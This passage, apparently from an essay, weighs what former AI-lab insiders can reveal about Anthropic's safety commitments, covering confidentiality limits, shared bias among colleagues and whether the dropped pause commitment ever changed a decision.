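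Confidentiality keeps the most useful details out of insiders' accounts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the practice, but softer limits remain. Carlsmith wrote that he spoke only for himself, but he showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose more sensible-sounding words for the press.

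Coxon, Marks, Benton and Zarkesh have different jobs and interests, but all say that fear of competitors keeps people building. Their agreement is good evidence that people at Anthropic sincerely believe the frontier argument, but much weaker evidence that the argument is correct, because colleagues who talk every day can share a mistake. Zarkesh recognised the extent of their shared bias only after leaving.

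Insiders could settle the narrower question of whether a particular commitment ever changed a decision. Someone who attended the meetings would know whether the old pause commitment had delayed a model, moved engineers onto security or made a test result unwelcome. None of those who left has described such a meeting. Zarkesh attributes the loss of the pause commitment to competitive pressure, but links to GovAI's published analysis and does not claim to have taken part in the decision. Karnofsky did take part, and his account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors is the most specific from any insider, but he was defending a change he had pushed for. METR's staff inside Anthropic could ask the people who made the decision, and have less reason than Karnofsky to defend it.
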